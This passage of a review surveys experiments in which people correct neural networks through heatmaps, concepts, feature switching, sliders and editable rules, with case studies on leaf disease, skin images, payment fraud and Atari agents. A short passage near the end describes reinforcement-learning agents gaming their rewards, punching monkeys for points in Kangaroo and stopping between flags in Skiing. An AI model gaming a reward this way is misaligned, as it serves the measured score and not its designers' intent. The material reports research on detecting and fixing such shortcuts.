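|---|---|---|
| None | 82.13% | 45.20% |
| 119, for wrong answers | 82.53% | 72.40% |
| 232, for unreasonable heatmaps | 81.86% | 79.47% |
| All 295 | 82.93% | 81.60% |

The network trained without drawings gave the right answer with an unreasonable heatmap on 310 of the 750 photographs. The third version produced better heatmaps than the second, which supports the case for inspecting correct answers. However, the third version also had nearly twice as many drawings to learn from.

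The accuracy gain from all 295 drawings amounts to six photographs and is not statistically significant. The correction may still have worked, because the test photographs came from the same collection and bicycles and rackets were presumably as useful there as in training. The heatmaps improved, but fine-tuning directly rewarded the network for better heatmaps, so the improvement doesn't prove that the network relied less on the surroundings. A test on photographs in which the usual associations were reversed would have shown whether it did.

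As a side effect, the number of photographs with a reasonable heatmap but a wrong answer rose from 33 to 94. Gao and colleagues noticed that the highlighted areas had shrunk, sometimes until they contained nothing a person could recognise, and suspected that this caused some of the errors.

Drawings improved the network's performance most when training data were scarce. With one training photograph per class, they improved a score for how well the network ranks the two classes by 7.7%. The gain fell to 5.8% with five photographs per class, 3.3% with ten and 1.9% with fifty. These figures are averages over ten random selections, so they are more reliable than the accuracy results, which came from single runs. Together with the medical results, they suggest that marking regions mainly substitutes for more data, at least when the test images resemble the training images.

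Gao and colleagues also found a case in which a computed score improved while people's ratings got worse. Attention Branch Network, an older method, adds a part to the network that produces heatmaps. After it was fine-tuned on 433 drawings, its heatmaps overlapped more with human drawings (0.29, up from 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match). A simulated study that measured only overlap would have shown an improvement, but the share of heatmaps that people judged reasonable fell from 22.9% to 5.9%. The heatmaps had spread to cover more of the person but also more of the surroundings.

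### Switching off features in text classifiers

The best evidence that people's judgements carry useful information comes from text classification. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) trained small classifiers with 30 internal features each. For every feature, they made a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most strongly, with stronger phrases in larger type. For each word cloud, ten online workers said which class the phrases suited, such as "surgeon" or "nurse", or that they could suit either. If the majority disagreed with how the network used a feature, the software switched that feature off and retrained the last layer.

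The earlier layers stayed frozen during this retraining, so the network could give more weight to its remaining features but could not use the common workaround of learning a new feature to replace what it had lost.

In a first experiment, the researchers used workers' ratings to divide the features of a restaurant-review classifier into three groups of ten. Switching off the lowest-rated group raised the average F1 score slightly, from 0.732 to 0.743. Switching off the middle group lowered it to 0.710, and switching off the highest-rated group lowered it to 0.676. Because the groups were the same size, the differences reflect the ratings rather than the number of features removed. HILL has no such comparison. The pattern was less clear for product reviews, where removing even the lowest-rated features slightly hurt performance.

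A later experiment tested whether the corrections help on a different kind of text. A classifier learned to separate Christian from atheist posts in online discussion groups, and many of its features for atheism responded to the names of people who posted there. Based on workers' answers, the software switched off about 14 of the 30 features. The F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on similar posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on religious and atheist web pages, as would be expected if the network had lost a shortcut. Gains were smaller when a classifier trained on clothing reviews was applied to reviews of music, other products and restaurants, since most of its features were already sound.

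Workers were less reliable when a feature mixed a legitimate cue with an illegitimate one. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues measured gender bias by adding two gaps: the difference between the overall error rate and the rate for texts that mention men, and the same difference for texts that mention women. If a network wrongly labels 10% of all harmless texts as abusive, but 5% of those about men and 20% of those about women, the total is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. For short biographies of surgeons and nurses, workers' choices reduced this figure from 0.250 to 0.163.

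For abusive messages, the same procedure increased bias from 0.232 to 0.303. Workers were told not to treat gender words as evidence for either class, but many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and workers kept these features because they were relevant to abuse. One annotator then switched off every feature that involved gender words, 18 of the 30 on average. Bias fell to 0.205, but the F1 score fell to 4 points below its original level. Switching off features could not separate the two cues cleanly because the network had combined them.

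The word clouds also had to suit the network. When the researchers tried a different network that reads text word by word in both directions, removing the middle-rated features did more damage than removing the highest-rated ones. They concluded that the word clouds might not represent this network's features accurately. If so, the workers may have judged the clouds well and still given poor corrections.

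### How large the tasks were

All these tasks were small, though in different ways. Gains in this table are in percentage points of accuracy unless otherwise noted.

| Work | People | Classes | What people corrected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HILL | 14 participants | 10 and 13 | A map, at four epochs | Best runs +1.6 and +2.2 |
| *SpaceEditing* | 8 users | 4 per task | A map, up to three times | Shown as curves |
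| Wei and colleagues | 4 users | 9 | 1 to 30 points on a map | +0.15 and +0.03 |
| Serrano e Silva and colleagues | None recruited | 2, 5 and 2 | Squares on 20 selected images | −2.0, +2.7 and +0.1 |
| Gao and colleagues | 1 annotator | 2 | 295 heatmaps | +0.8, not significant |
| Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues | 10 workers per question | 2 or 4 | 30 features per network | F1 from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages |

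The number of distances between classes that a person could adjust on a map grows faster than the number of classes. Ten classes form 45 pairs, and the 200 bird species from the earlier experiments would form 19,900. A person could move species in groups, but this would give the network coarser information.

Judging heatmaps takes time even with only two classes. The people who compared the four versions of Gao and colleagues' network had 3,000 heatmaps to judge, which would take more than eight hours at 10 seconds each. They spread the work over five days on average. Gao and colleagues had expected the task to be light. They suggest letting one person use rules to find suspicious heatmaps, such as those that highlight anything other than people, and correct many at once.

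*FIND* requires more human effort as the number of features grows. With ten workers per feature, a network with 30 features needs 300 answers. BERT, a language model from 2018 that is tiny by current standards, has 768 features in the corresponding layer and would need 7,680. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest switching off attention heads instead, which are larger components that determine how the model combines information from different words. People would have fewer components to judge, but each would probably respond to more kinds of text, so more of them would be only partly right, as with the abusive messages.

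## Experiments on whether people give the right corrections

Studies in which people correct a network between training rounds seldom have a reference set of right corrections to compare against. For example, there is no known correct position for a photograph of an airplane on a map, so researchers judge people's arrangements by their effect on accuracy. Corrections to named concepts can be checked more directly. If a person clicks the "striped chest" box, researchers can check whether the bird has a striped chest. In most experiments that allow this check, people make the corrections at prediction time rather than during training.

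Experiments in which people correct a model at prediction time apply partly to training, because in both settings a person has to notice that an internal value is wrong, know the right value and take the trouble to enter it. But at prediction time the answer changes as soon as the person clicks, and a second click undoes a mistake. During training the effect appears only after more gradient descent, and a mistake can affect every later input. Someone who uses a model as an adviser also has little reason to repair a concept once they have made up their mind, because they want to get their own answer right, whereas someone training a model is there to repair it. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how accurately people correct a model than of how often they would do it if it were their job.

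### Fraudulent emails and two sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 705 people recruited online. Of these, 363 judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 distinguished Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. The model for each task had six concepts, which fits people's preference for short lists. The email concepts included "problem alert", "time pressure" and "reply request". The researchers removed sender addresses from the emails so that people could not rely on a clue the model lacked.

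Each person classified ten items, eight that the model got right and two that it got wrong, and never learned whether their own answers were correct. Different groups received different support.

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on birds the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| The answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
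| The answer and concepts people could change | 83% | 83% | 89% |

With emails, people given any of the three kinds of support did better than people given none, and the three kinds did not clearly differ. With birds, only the two groups that saw concepts did clearly better than the unaided group, and neither did clearly better than the group that saw the answer alone. The comparison with the unaided group is less reliable here because the researchers excluded 38% of the people recruited for the bird experiment, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those failures were in the unaided group.

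The emails that the model got wrong are more relevant to correction. On these, people who saw fixed concepts beat the answer-only group by 68% to 55%. People who could change the concepts did not clearly beat the answer-only group, so the benefit seems to have come from seeing the concepts and not from correcting them.

For the birds the model got wrong, people who could change concepts were right 60% of the time. The published averages imply roughly 55% for people who saw only the model's answer and 70% for people with no help. These differences are not statistically clear, but the email results tend in the same direction. Seeing a wrong answer may make people less likely to notice errors in the concepts that led to it. If so, a tool for correcting models during training should ask people to judge the concepts before it shows them the answer.

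### How often a change is an improvement

People with clickable boxes changed wrong concepts more often than right ones. In the email group, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, and in the bird group, 33% and 5%. But 31 of the 87 people in the email group and 30 of the 86 in the bird group never changed anything, although the instructions had asked them to adjust the boxes to match their own view even when they agreed with the model's answer. They had little to gain from making corrections, because the bonus went to the people who classified most accurately, not to those who corrected best.

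Among people who clicked at least once, the share of wrong concepts they changed rises to about 34% for emails and 51% for birds.

These rates determine whether a set of corrections improves the concepts overall. Let e be the share of displayed concepts that are wrong, h the share of wrong concepts that people change, and f the share of right concepts that they change. The average gain per concept is

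errors removed − errors added = h × e − f × (1 − e)

This is positive only if e is larger than f ÷ (h + f), which comes to 29% for the emails and 13% for the birds. The email model's test scores imply that about 10% of its concept values were wrong. Out of 1,000 values, people correcting at the measured rates would then fix 22 and spoil 81. The bird model was much worse at detecting concepts, with nearly 40% wrong by the stored labels, so people would fix about 130 and spoil 30. If training brought the bird model's errors down to 10%, the same people would fix 33 and spoil 45. Corrections from the same people can thus help early in training and do harm later, when fewer errors remain. (The calculation assumes that nobody clicks a box back to its original state.)

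The email figures may understate how accurate the participants were. Language models had produced the stored labels for the email concepts, and when two of the researchers labelled the emails in the experiment, they agreed on only 74% of concepts, compared with 90% for the birds. Some changes counted as mistakes may therefore be reasonable disagreements. In both tasks, the instructions stated which answer each concept supported, so a person who had already decided on "Savannah" could have clicked "striped chest" just to make the boxes agree with that choice. Such a click would look like a judgement about the chest but provide no new information about it.

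Changing concepts was associated with better answers for birds but not for emails. People identified 88% of birds correctly when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Much of this difference may be because the email model had little room to improve. It classified 92.3% of its test emails correctly using its own concept values and 93% using the stored values, so even perfect corrections, like those in the simulated experiments, would have raised its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Using the stored values raised the bird model's accuracy from 81.4% to 100%, although this was an easy test because every bird of a species had the same stored values.

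Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models are most likely to help when people feel unsure about the task, the concepts are easy to identify, and people actually use the controls. The first two conditions are hard to separate on this evidence, because the emails were familiar and had vague concepts, while the birds were unfamiliar and had clear ones. The first condition also matters less for training, because an expert who is sure of the answer may not need the model's help but may be the best person to correct it.

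Evidence for the third condition comes mainly from the bird study. After the researchers excluded everyone who never clicked, accuracy in the group with changeable concepts rose from 83% to 86%, just enough to differ significantly from the answer-only group. The people who clicked may simply have been more attentive. The researchers think this cannot fully explain the result, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement in the email study. But the odds ratio for a correct answer, compared with unaided people, rose in both studies, from 1.98 to 2.69 for birds and from 1.65 to 2.04 for emails, which weakens their argument.

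### Skin images and blackjack

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) studied corrections made by twelve doctors, consultants and trainees who knew dermatology. They looked at ten images and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on seven of the ten. It used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and participants could correct each one by moving a slider between 0 and 1.

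Another 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts described the cards on the table. Half had an accurate model. The other half had one trained on cards with differently drawn aces and sevens, so it made more mistakes on the cards in the game. Only 52 players had sliders.

Seven of the 12 medical participants moved a slider, as did 23 of the 52 players who could. Furby and colleagues counted a change as an error correction if the person changed the concept only once for that image or blackjack move and set it close to 0 or 1. They counted every other change as exploration, in which someone moves a slider to see how the model responds. By this rule, 48 of the 93 changes to the skin model were corrections, as were 72 of the 159 changes to the inaccurate blackjack model and 11 of the 84 changes to the accurate one.

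The rule is crude because it counts a doctor who moves "plaque" to 0.8 because they are fairly sure of it as exploring, and a player who pushes a slider to 1 out of curiosity as correcting. But the difference between the two blackjack models is large and in the expected direction. This difference also shows why a training program should not learn from every movement it records. A tool could let people experiment freely and then ask them to submit only the changes they believe in.

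Players agreed with the blackjack model on 86.7% of moves when they had adjusted a slider and 77.1% when they had not. The researchers interpret agreement as trust, but much of the increase comes from how they measured agreement. After a change, a player counted as agreeing if their move matched either the model's original advice or its revised advice. Players who made changes matched the original advice 76.7% of the time, about as often as those who made none. The increase came from moves that matched only the revised advice, which the players had helped to produce. A player can get this result by adjusting sliders until the model recommends the move they already intended to make.

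By the same generous measure, the medical participants agreed with the model on 78.1% of the images where they made changes and 81.8% of those where they made none. Where they made changes, they matched the model's original answer on 65.6% of images. The model was right on 70% of the images overall, so the researchers suggest that people who made no changes trusted it too much. Another possible explanation is that people moved sliders mainly on images where they already doubted the model.

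Changing concepts did not significantly improve people's accuracy in either task. In the medical study, participants who made changes were right 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%, but with so few people, the study could have detected only a very large difference. In the blackjack study, just seeing the concepts significantly improved accuracy compared with seeing none.

People's changes made the concepts more accurate in most cases, but not with the accurate blackjack model. Only the inaccurate blackjack model's answers improved. Furby and colleagues suspect that people and models weight the concepts differently. For example, a dermatologist may correct a sign that matters a great deal in a clinic but has little weight in the model's task predictor. This problem may be smaller during training, because further training can adjust the predictor as well as the concepts.

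### Steering an image model

A sparse autoencoder gives people many more features to choose from than a bottleneck model does, and nobody has checked most of them. In *From Attribution to Action* (April 2026), Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues asked eight machine-learning researchers and engineers to repair an image model's mistakes by adjusting such features. The model, CLIP, matches images to written labels. The tool ranked its features by their influence on the answer and showed each with a description and the images that activated it most strongly. Participants then moved a slider m, which changed a feature according to

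new value = old value × (1 + m)

Setting m to −1 removes the feature and setting it to 1 doubles it. This is activation steering, a kind of prediction-time correction.

The researchers had chosen two faults. In one, words written across a picture overrode what the picture showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman moved the model's answer towards a lower-status job. Participants first studied the features without the sliders. Seven of the eight recognised the problem with the text, and all recognised the gender bias. With the sliders, everyone corrected the answers in both tasks, after an average of 2.1 attempts for the text and 1.5 for the bias.

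Despite the perfect success rate, not everyone found the right correction. One participant corrected the text example on the fourth attempt without recognising the fault or the feature behind it. The tool displayed the true label, so people could keep moving sliders until the right answer appeared. Seven of the eight suppressed suspicious features, but two also strengthened features that belonged to the right answer, such as bananas in a picture of a banana. Strengthening those features corrects the answer for that picture but leaves the model just as sensitive to written words. Training on such a change would reward the network for responding more strongly to bananas.

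Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that the faults were easy to see in the pictures and that the result provides little evidence about subtler ones. Only one participant understood how the slider worked. Several others thought that it changed the model's weights, which is what a training-time correction would do. Three participants worried that changing one feature would disturb others, and three pointed out that a repair to one image might not work for the next. One asked for a score that would show the effect on the whole model, so that people could decide whether a local repair was worth its side effects. Such a score would be even more useful during training, where the side effects are permanent.

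### Rewriting a model's rules

People's edits changed the model itself in *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026). Its tool, CoExplain, presents a small neural network as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether a house's living area is above a certain size. When a person edits the tree, the software converts it back into a network that gives the same answers as the edited tree. It can also train that network further to improve the thresholds or rearrange the tree, staying as close to the person's version as they ask.

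The 43 participants worked with data on incomes, house prices and heart disease, with four or five attributes for each. To make the participants and the model disagree, the researchers trained the model on one part of the data and gave the participants a guideline rule learned from another part. One group could only read the model's rules, another could edit them by hand, and the third could edit them with the software's help.

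| Group | Accuracy on the model's original data | Accuracy on the guideline's data |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 78.9% | 49.5% |
| Edited by hand | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Edited with help | 69.9% | 75.7% |

Editing by hand improved the model's score by about 22 points on the data that people had learned about and lowered it by 19 points on the model's original data. The overall test for a difference between groups in the last column was not statistically significant, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The clear loss on the original data shows how much a person's edits can damage a model. Whether the edits were right depends on which data the model will be used on, which the people making them could not know. They applied what the guideline had taught them, and could just as easily have introduced errors from a mistaken guideline.

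The software's help recovered about half of the loss on the original data and cut editing time from 7.2 to 3.4 minutes. This suggests having people decide what should matter and using the data to set the exact thresholds, which participants in an earlier trial had found particularly difficult. But most of the 14 people in that trial preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones, and one said that concentrating on accuracy made her use less logic. An expert may have good reason to reject an accurate rule that depends on a shortcut, but the same preference will also lead people to reject a true rule that they find surprising.

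### What giving feedback does to trust

People who correct a model over many rounds also judge whether it is improving. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, July 2026) reports three experiments on how reliable these judgments are. The system was right 80% of the time in every round and ignored all feedback, although some participants believed it was learning from them.

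In the first experiment, 107 online workers checked whether a system had correctly drawn boxes around human faces in photographs. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes. Those who redrew boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse, though the difference was only just significant. Whether people believed the system used their feedback made no significant difference. In every group, people's estimates of the system's accuracy fell between the first round and the last.

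According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback lowered trust in this task, but the trust ratings in the experiment did not differ significantly between the groups. The same team found lower trust in a 2020 study, which supplied the data for two of the four groups. The evidence that correcting a system reduces trust in it is therefore weaker than the abstract suggests.

The other two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, used passages from history and computer science textbooks. Some participants also edited the list of five words that had most influenced each classification, much as they might correct an explanation during training. The type of feedback had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy. This time, estimated accuracy rose from the first round to the last in every group, including people who had no reason to think the system was changing. Honeycutt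 and colleagues suggest that correcting obvious errors makes them more memorable, so people underrate the system. They also suggest that giving feedback that is partly a matter of opinion feels more like teaching the system to reason as they do. They did not test this explanation directly, and the tasks differed in other ways. For example, the text system showed reasons for its answers and the face detector did not.

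In all three experiments people saw a trend that did not exist. Someone who corrects a network between epochs needs a measured score, rather than their own impression, to decide whether the corrections are working and when to stop. The score should come from examples they did not use to make the corrections.

Bogani and colleagues also found little effect on trust overall. People who had changed concepts gave a lower rating than the answer-only group on one of eight measures. They were less inclined to think that the system could outperform a human novice. They had looked closely at a model that often got its concepts wrong, so their lower opinion may have been accurate.

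### Selective correctors and people who never correct

Participants were more than six times as likely to change a wrong bird concept as a right one, and more than twice as likely with the vaguer email concepts. In the blackjack study, players made fewer changes over time when the concepts were right, but kept making about two per move when some were wrong. These differences would not have appeared if people had clicked at random or lost interest.

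Against this, many people who could have made corrections made none.

| Experiment | People who could make changes | People who made none |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 87 | 31 (36%) |
| Sparrows | 86 | 30 (35%) |
| Skin images | 12 | 5 (42%) |
| Blackjack | 52 | 29 (56%) |
| Steering CLIP | 8 | 0 |

The last row suggests that this depends largely on how researchers set the task. In the first four experiments, people could make their decisions without using the controls, whereas the people who steered CLIP had to repair something. A training tool can require a yes or no for every concept it shows, as the earlier study of word clouds did, so people's failure to volunteer corrections is probably not a serious obstacle. False corrections are harder to prevent, and requiring answers could produce more of them.

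Asking two people and accepting only the changes they agree on would reduce false corrections. People who used the boxes in the bird study changed about 51% of wrong concepts and 8% of right ones. If two such people judged independently, both would change 26% of the wrong concepts but only 0.6% of the right ones. Accepting their shared changes would fix more concepts than it broke whenever more than about 2% of the concepts were wrong, though nearly three-quarters of the errors would remain after one pass. The benefit would be smaller in practice because people probably overlook the same faint stripes and share the same misconceptions. None of these experiments tested combined corrections.

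## Case studies in plant science, medical imaging, fraud detection and games

Most participants in these experiments worked with concepts that someone else had listed. In a case study, the expert usually has to find the network's fault before correcting it. Four cases, published between 2020 and 2024, concern sugar beet leaves, medical images, online payments and Atari games. None reports how long the expert's work took, and the expert was probably one of the researchers in all but the payments case.

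### Sugar beet leaves

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, trained networks to recognise leaves infected with Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease. They cut small discs from the leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient gel) and photographed them on five consecutive days with a hyperspectral camera, which records many narrow bands of light, including some invisible to the eye. One network received bands from this whole range, and another only red, green and blue. The hyperspectral network reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on healthy and infected leaves) of 99%, and the colour network reached 89%.

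The researchers found the 99% accuracy suspicious because only about half the infected discs had visible spots. They computed heatmaps for the test images and used software to group similar ones, so they could review a few of the network's strategies instead of hundreds of pictures. On infected discs, the hyperspectral network relied on the gel, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The gel under infected leaves did reflect light differently, but that cue would be useless in a field.

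A plant physiologist looked at the predictions and heatmaps and judged that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. The researchers turned this rule into masks covering everything except the leaf in all 2,410 images. They call the interaction simulated because she did not correct images one by one during training. They applied the penalty on marked regions to a late layer of the network and retrained it from the original starting weights, so the penalty did not have to correct a network that already relied on the gel.

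They had no images without the misleading gel, so they made some by replacing the background with a uniform value.

| Background in the test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the backgrounds | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole images | 50% | 82% |

In the last test, the original network recognised the disease no better than guessing, which would score 50%. The corrected network also did worse on the altered images than on the unaltered ones. It may still have used the background a little, or the uniform backgrounds may have been too different from its training images.

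The same correction did not fully work on the colour network. Its accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and it still relied partly on the background, although the researchers tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 1,000. They point out that the corrected hyperspectral network mainly used light outside the visible range, which the colour network never received. Penalising the colour network's use of the background could not supply that missing information.

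The physiologist knew where the right cue had to be, but not always what it looked like. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that even an expert cannot be sure what a valid explanation would be for a leaf in the early stages of disease. Only half of the infected discs had visible spots, so a network that recognised those and every healthy disc, but no other infected ones, would have a balanced accuracy of 75%. The corrected network scored higher even with the backgrounds replaced, so it probably detected something in the leaf that people cannot see. This suggests that even when no expert knows the right features, an expert can help by ruling out places where they cannot be.

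The result has another possible explanation. The researchers sprayed the infected plants with spores and sealed them in plastic bags for two days, but left the healthy plants untreated. The spraying or the humidity could also have changed the leaves, and masking the background would not remove that shortcut.

In a separate study with 106 people, Schramowski and colleagues tested whether people object to right answers reached for the wrong reasons. Participants watched a simulated learner improve until it classified simple black-and-white patterns perfectly. Those who saw it settle on a wrong rule trusted it less than those who saw the correct rule or no explanation. They could recognise the wrong rule because the researchers had told them the right one at the start.

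### Skin photographs and hand X-rays

The sugar beet correction needed a mask for every image. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) automates most of this work in a four-step cycle.

1. Reveal the fault. Software groups unusual heatmaps, or shows the image regions that mattered most to each of the network's internal concepts. A person decides whether any of them look suspicious.
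2. Locate it. The suspicious group supplies examples of, say, photographs with a band-aid. A linear classifier trained on these examples finds a direction in the latent space that corresponds to band-aids. The software multiplies each entry of an image's internal representation by the matching entry of that direction, then traces the products back to the pixels to make a mask.
3. Revise the network by fine-tuning it, for instance with a penalty on the masked regions.
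4. Test it on ordinary images and on images with the band-aid pasted in, then look for further faults.

In this study, recognising one suspicious group is enough to correct the network on every affected image, whereas the doctors who moved sliders at prediction time in the earlier skin-image study changed one answer at a time. The researchers do not report a clinician taking part, so they presumably judged the groups themselves. They used 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, in which earlier research had identified band-aids, rulers and ink marks as misleading cues.

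A subtler shortcut turned up in a collection of 12,611 X-rays of children's hands. Radiologists place a lead letter "L" beside the hand to show which side of the body it is. The images are scaled so that all hands appear a similar size, which makes the letter look larger next to a small child's hand. The network could therefore estimate a child's age from the size of the letter instead of from the bones. Displaying the network's internal concepts revealed this shortcut, but the grouped heatmaps did not.

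For the skin photographs, Pahde and colleagues corrected the VGG-16 network for three cues in turn. Each cell in the middle two columns lists the figures for ink marks, band-aids and rulers, in that order.

| Cues corrected so far | Share of the heatmap on the cue | Accuracy with the cue pasted in | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4%, 45.5%, 24.2% | 71.8%, 71.5%, 68.7% | 80.1% |
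| Ink marks | 13.1%, 35.0%, 21.3% | 72.2%, 72.6%, 68.4% | 80.0% |
| Ink marks and band-aids | 12.8%, 16.8%, 16.8% | 72.3%, 74.6%, 68.6% | 79.7% |
| All three | 14.6%, 15.7%, 8.5% | 72.4%, 74.5%, 71.8% | 79.9% |

The heatmaps changed much more than the answers. Accuracy rose by about 3 points on images with a band-aid or ruler pasted in, and by less than 1 on images with ink marks. Accuracy on these altered images remained well below that on ordinary images, though a pasted band-aid may also cover part of the lesion. The researchers kept each earlier penalty while adding the next, to stop the network from relearning old shortcuts. They found no new shortcuts, but they fine-tuned only the last layers, and they warn that retraining more of the network might produce some.

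They also planted a stronger shortcut by adding a piece of text to 10% of the melanoma photographs in the training set. When they put the text in every test photograph, the accuracy of three networks collapsed. The results of the best correction for each network differed widely.

| Network | Accuracy without the text | With the text, before correction | With the text, after the best correction |
|---|---|---|---|
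| VGG-16 | 86.9% | 19.1% | 32.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 89.5% | 35.6% | 75.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 90.8% | 30.2% | 79.4% |

Pahde and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning the end of VGG-16 was not enough for it to learn another way of doing the task, even though the text's share of the heatmap fell from 76.3% to 12.0%. For EfficientNet-B0, the correction that worked best added the text's direction to the internal representation of every image, which makes the direction useless for telling classes apart. Accuracy recovered, but the text's share of the heatmap rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%. A person using heatmaps to decide when to stop would have made the wrong decision for both networks.

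A later extension, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), reduces the labelling further. It starts with a set of images that contain the fault, uses them to find the corresponding direction, and searches the remaining images for more examples.

### Payment fraud

In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) worked with experts who made many separate judgements. They built their network, JOEL, at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. JOEL reads the details of an online payment, scores 12 concepts, such as "suspicious email" and "good customer history", and uses these scores to predict whether the payment is fraudulent. In the intended use, an analyst sees the prediction and the concepts, then marks the patterns that justified their own decision, which provides new training data.

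No one had labelled the concepts in the company's 9.3 million payments, so the researchers took labels from an older system of hand-written rules. For example, if a rule detected that a customer had tried several cards in a week, the payment received the labels "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". JOEL learned to reproduce these labels well, with an average AUC of 0.84. AUC is the chance that the model scores a payment with the concept above one without it, and guessing would give 0.5.

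Three of the company's fraud experts then reviewed 1,561 payments, choosing the concepts that applied and deciding whether each payment was fraudulent. The researchers fine-tuned JOEL on 1,000 of these reviews and tested it on the other 561, where its average AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.61.

Before this training, the network matched the rules closely but predicted the experts' labels barely better than chance. On "suspicious items", its AUC was 0.85 against the rules' labels and 0.29 against the experts'. A correction simulated from the rules would therefore have looked like expert knowledge but would not have reflected the experts' judgments.

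The experts' labels raised the score for "suspicious items" to 0.71 and for "suspicious IP" (the customer's internet address) from 0.48 to 0.72. These two concepts account for most of the improvement, and the other ten gained less than 0.01 on average. Four concepts got worse, and four ended below 0.5, which means the network tended to rank payments in the wrong order on those four. Balayan and colleagues suspect that the experts understood some concepts differently, and suggest keeping only feedback that several experts agree on.

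The experts were not very accurate either. They scored between 0.60 and 0.64 in a preliminary check, where the researchers had set a minimum of 0.5 for taking part. Fraud is hard to recognise, so these scores may not reflect a lack of skill, but the experts' low accuracy limits what a network can learn from their judgement. Balayan and colleagues report no fraud-detection score after the experts' feedback, so it is unclear whether more expert-like concepts made JOEL better at detecting fraud.

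### The Pong player that ignored the ball

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes networks, called agents, that learned to play Atari games by trial and error. An agent learns from a reward, here mostly points in the game, instead of from labelled examples. The paper's Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents work in stages. The first lists the objects on the screen, and the second computes relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small network then learns to choose a move from these values, and software converts that network into a decision tree that people can read.

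In Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth, the tree showed that the agent placed its paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball. Over 100,000 frames of play, the researchers found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle.

Ordinary agents, which learn directly from the pixels, had the same weakness. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, both kinds of agent did about as badly as random play. The ordinary agents' heatmaps had not revealed this weakness, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that played properly.

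The researchers acted as the experts themselves. They deleted the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. It scored 17.5 on ordinary Pong, against 17.2 without their guidance, and could also play against the invisible opponent. They had also removed other concepts, such as colour, but only deleting the opponent made that shortcut impossible. The agent could not work around this because its moves depended entirely on the list, and the only remaining object that tracked the opponent was the ball.

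In two other games, the researchers had to change the reward, which guides the agent from the outside instead of correcting an internal representation. In Kangaroo, the agent collected points by punching monkeys instead of climbing to rescue its baby, until the researchers also rewarded progress towards the baby. In Skiing, they first rewarded the agent for being close to the two flags it had to pass between. This failed because the agent learned to stop between the flags, so they added a reward for speed.

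This approach depends on a short list of objects. The researchers took the objects from the game's memory, which describes them almost perfectly, and they note that a game with a maze would need other kinds of concepts. As with pairs of classes on a map, the number of relations grows faster than the number of objects. In Kangaroo, which has many objects, training took over 21 hours with the full list of concepts and 6 hours with the shortened one.

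### Simplified games in 2025

Weaknesses like the one fixed in the Pong player remain common. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on altered versions of 17 Atari games without retraining them. Most of the alterations made the game easier, so added difficulty cannot explain any drop in performance on those versions.

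In the altered Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. This should help a player who follows the ball, but five of the six ordinary types of agent went from winning to losing heavily. DQN, a well-known type, fell from 19 points ahead to 15 behind. Only IMPALA, which has a more elaborate network, still won, though its lead fell from 9 points to 6. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the researchers stopped all the cars, and DQN's score fell from 27 to 0.

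About 130 people without special gaming experience also played 15 of the games, with at least eight people per game. They did better on the altered version in 13 games, whereas even IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15. Agents that received a list of objects performed much better when colours changed, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops. The agents with readable decision trees were the most robust, losing less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 games.

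Blüml and colleagues interpret the drops as evidence that agents consistently learn shortcuts. This is convincing for Pong, because the earlier work had identified the cue. The evidence is less direct in other games. An agent that has never encountered a stationary car may fail because the situation is unfamiliar, even if it did not learn a shortcut. People also practiced the original version for up to 30 minutes before playing the altered one, which probably helped them.

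The researchers picked 15 versions on which most agents did worse than in the original game and people were expected to do at least as well, so 10 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often agents learn shortcuts. The results do show that the problem extends well beyond one game and one training method, and that an agent with a high score in the original game may still have learned a shortcut.

### From single cases to a success rate

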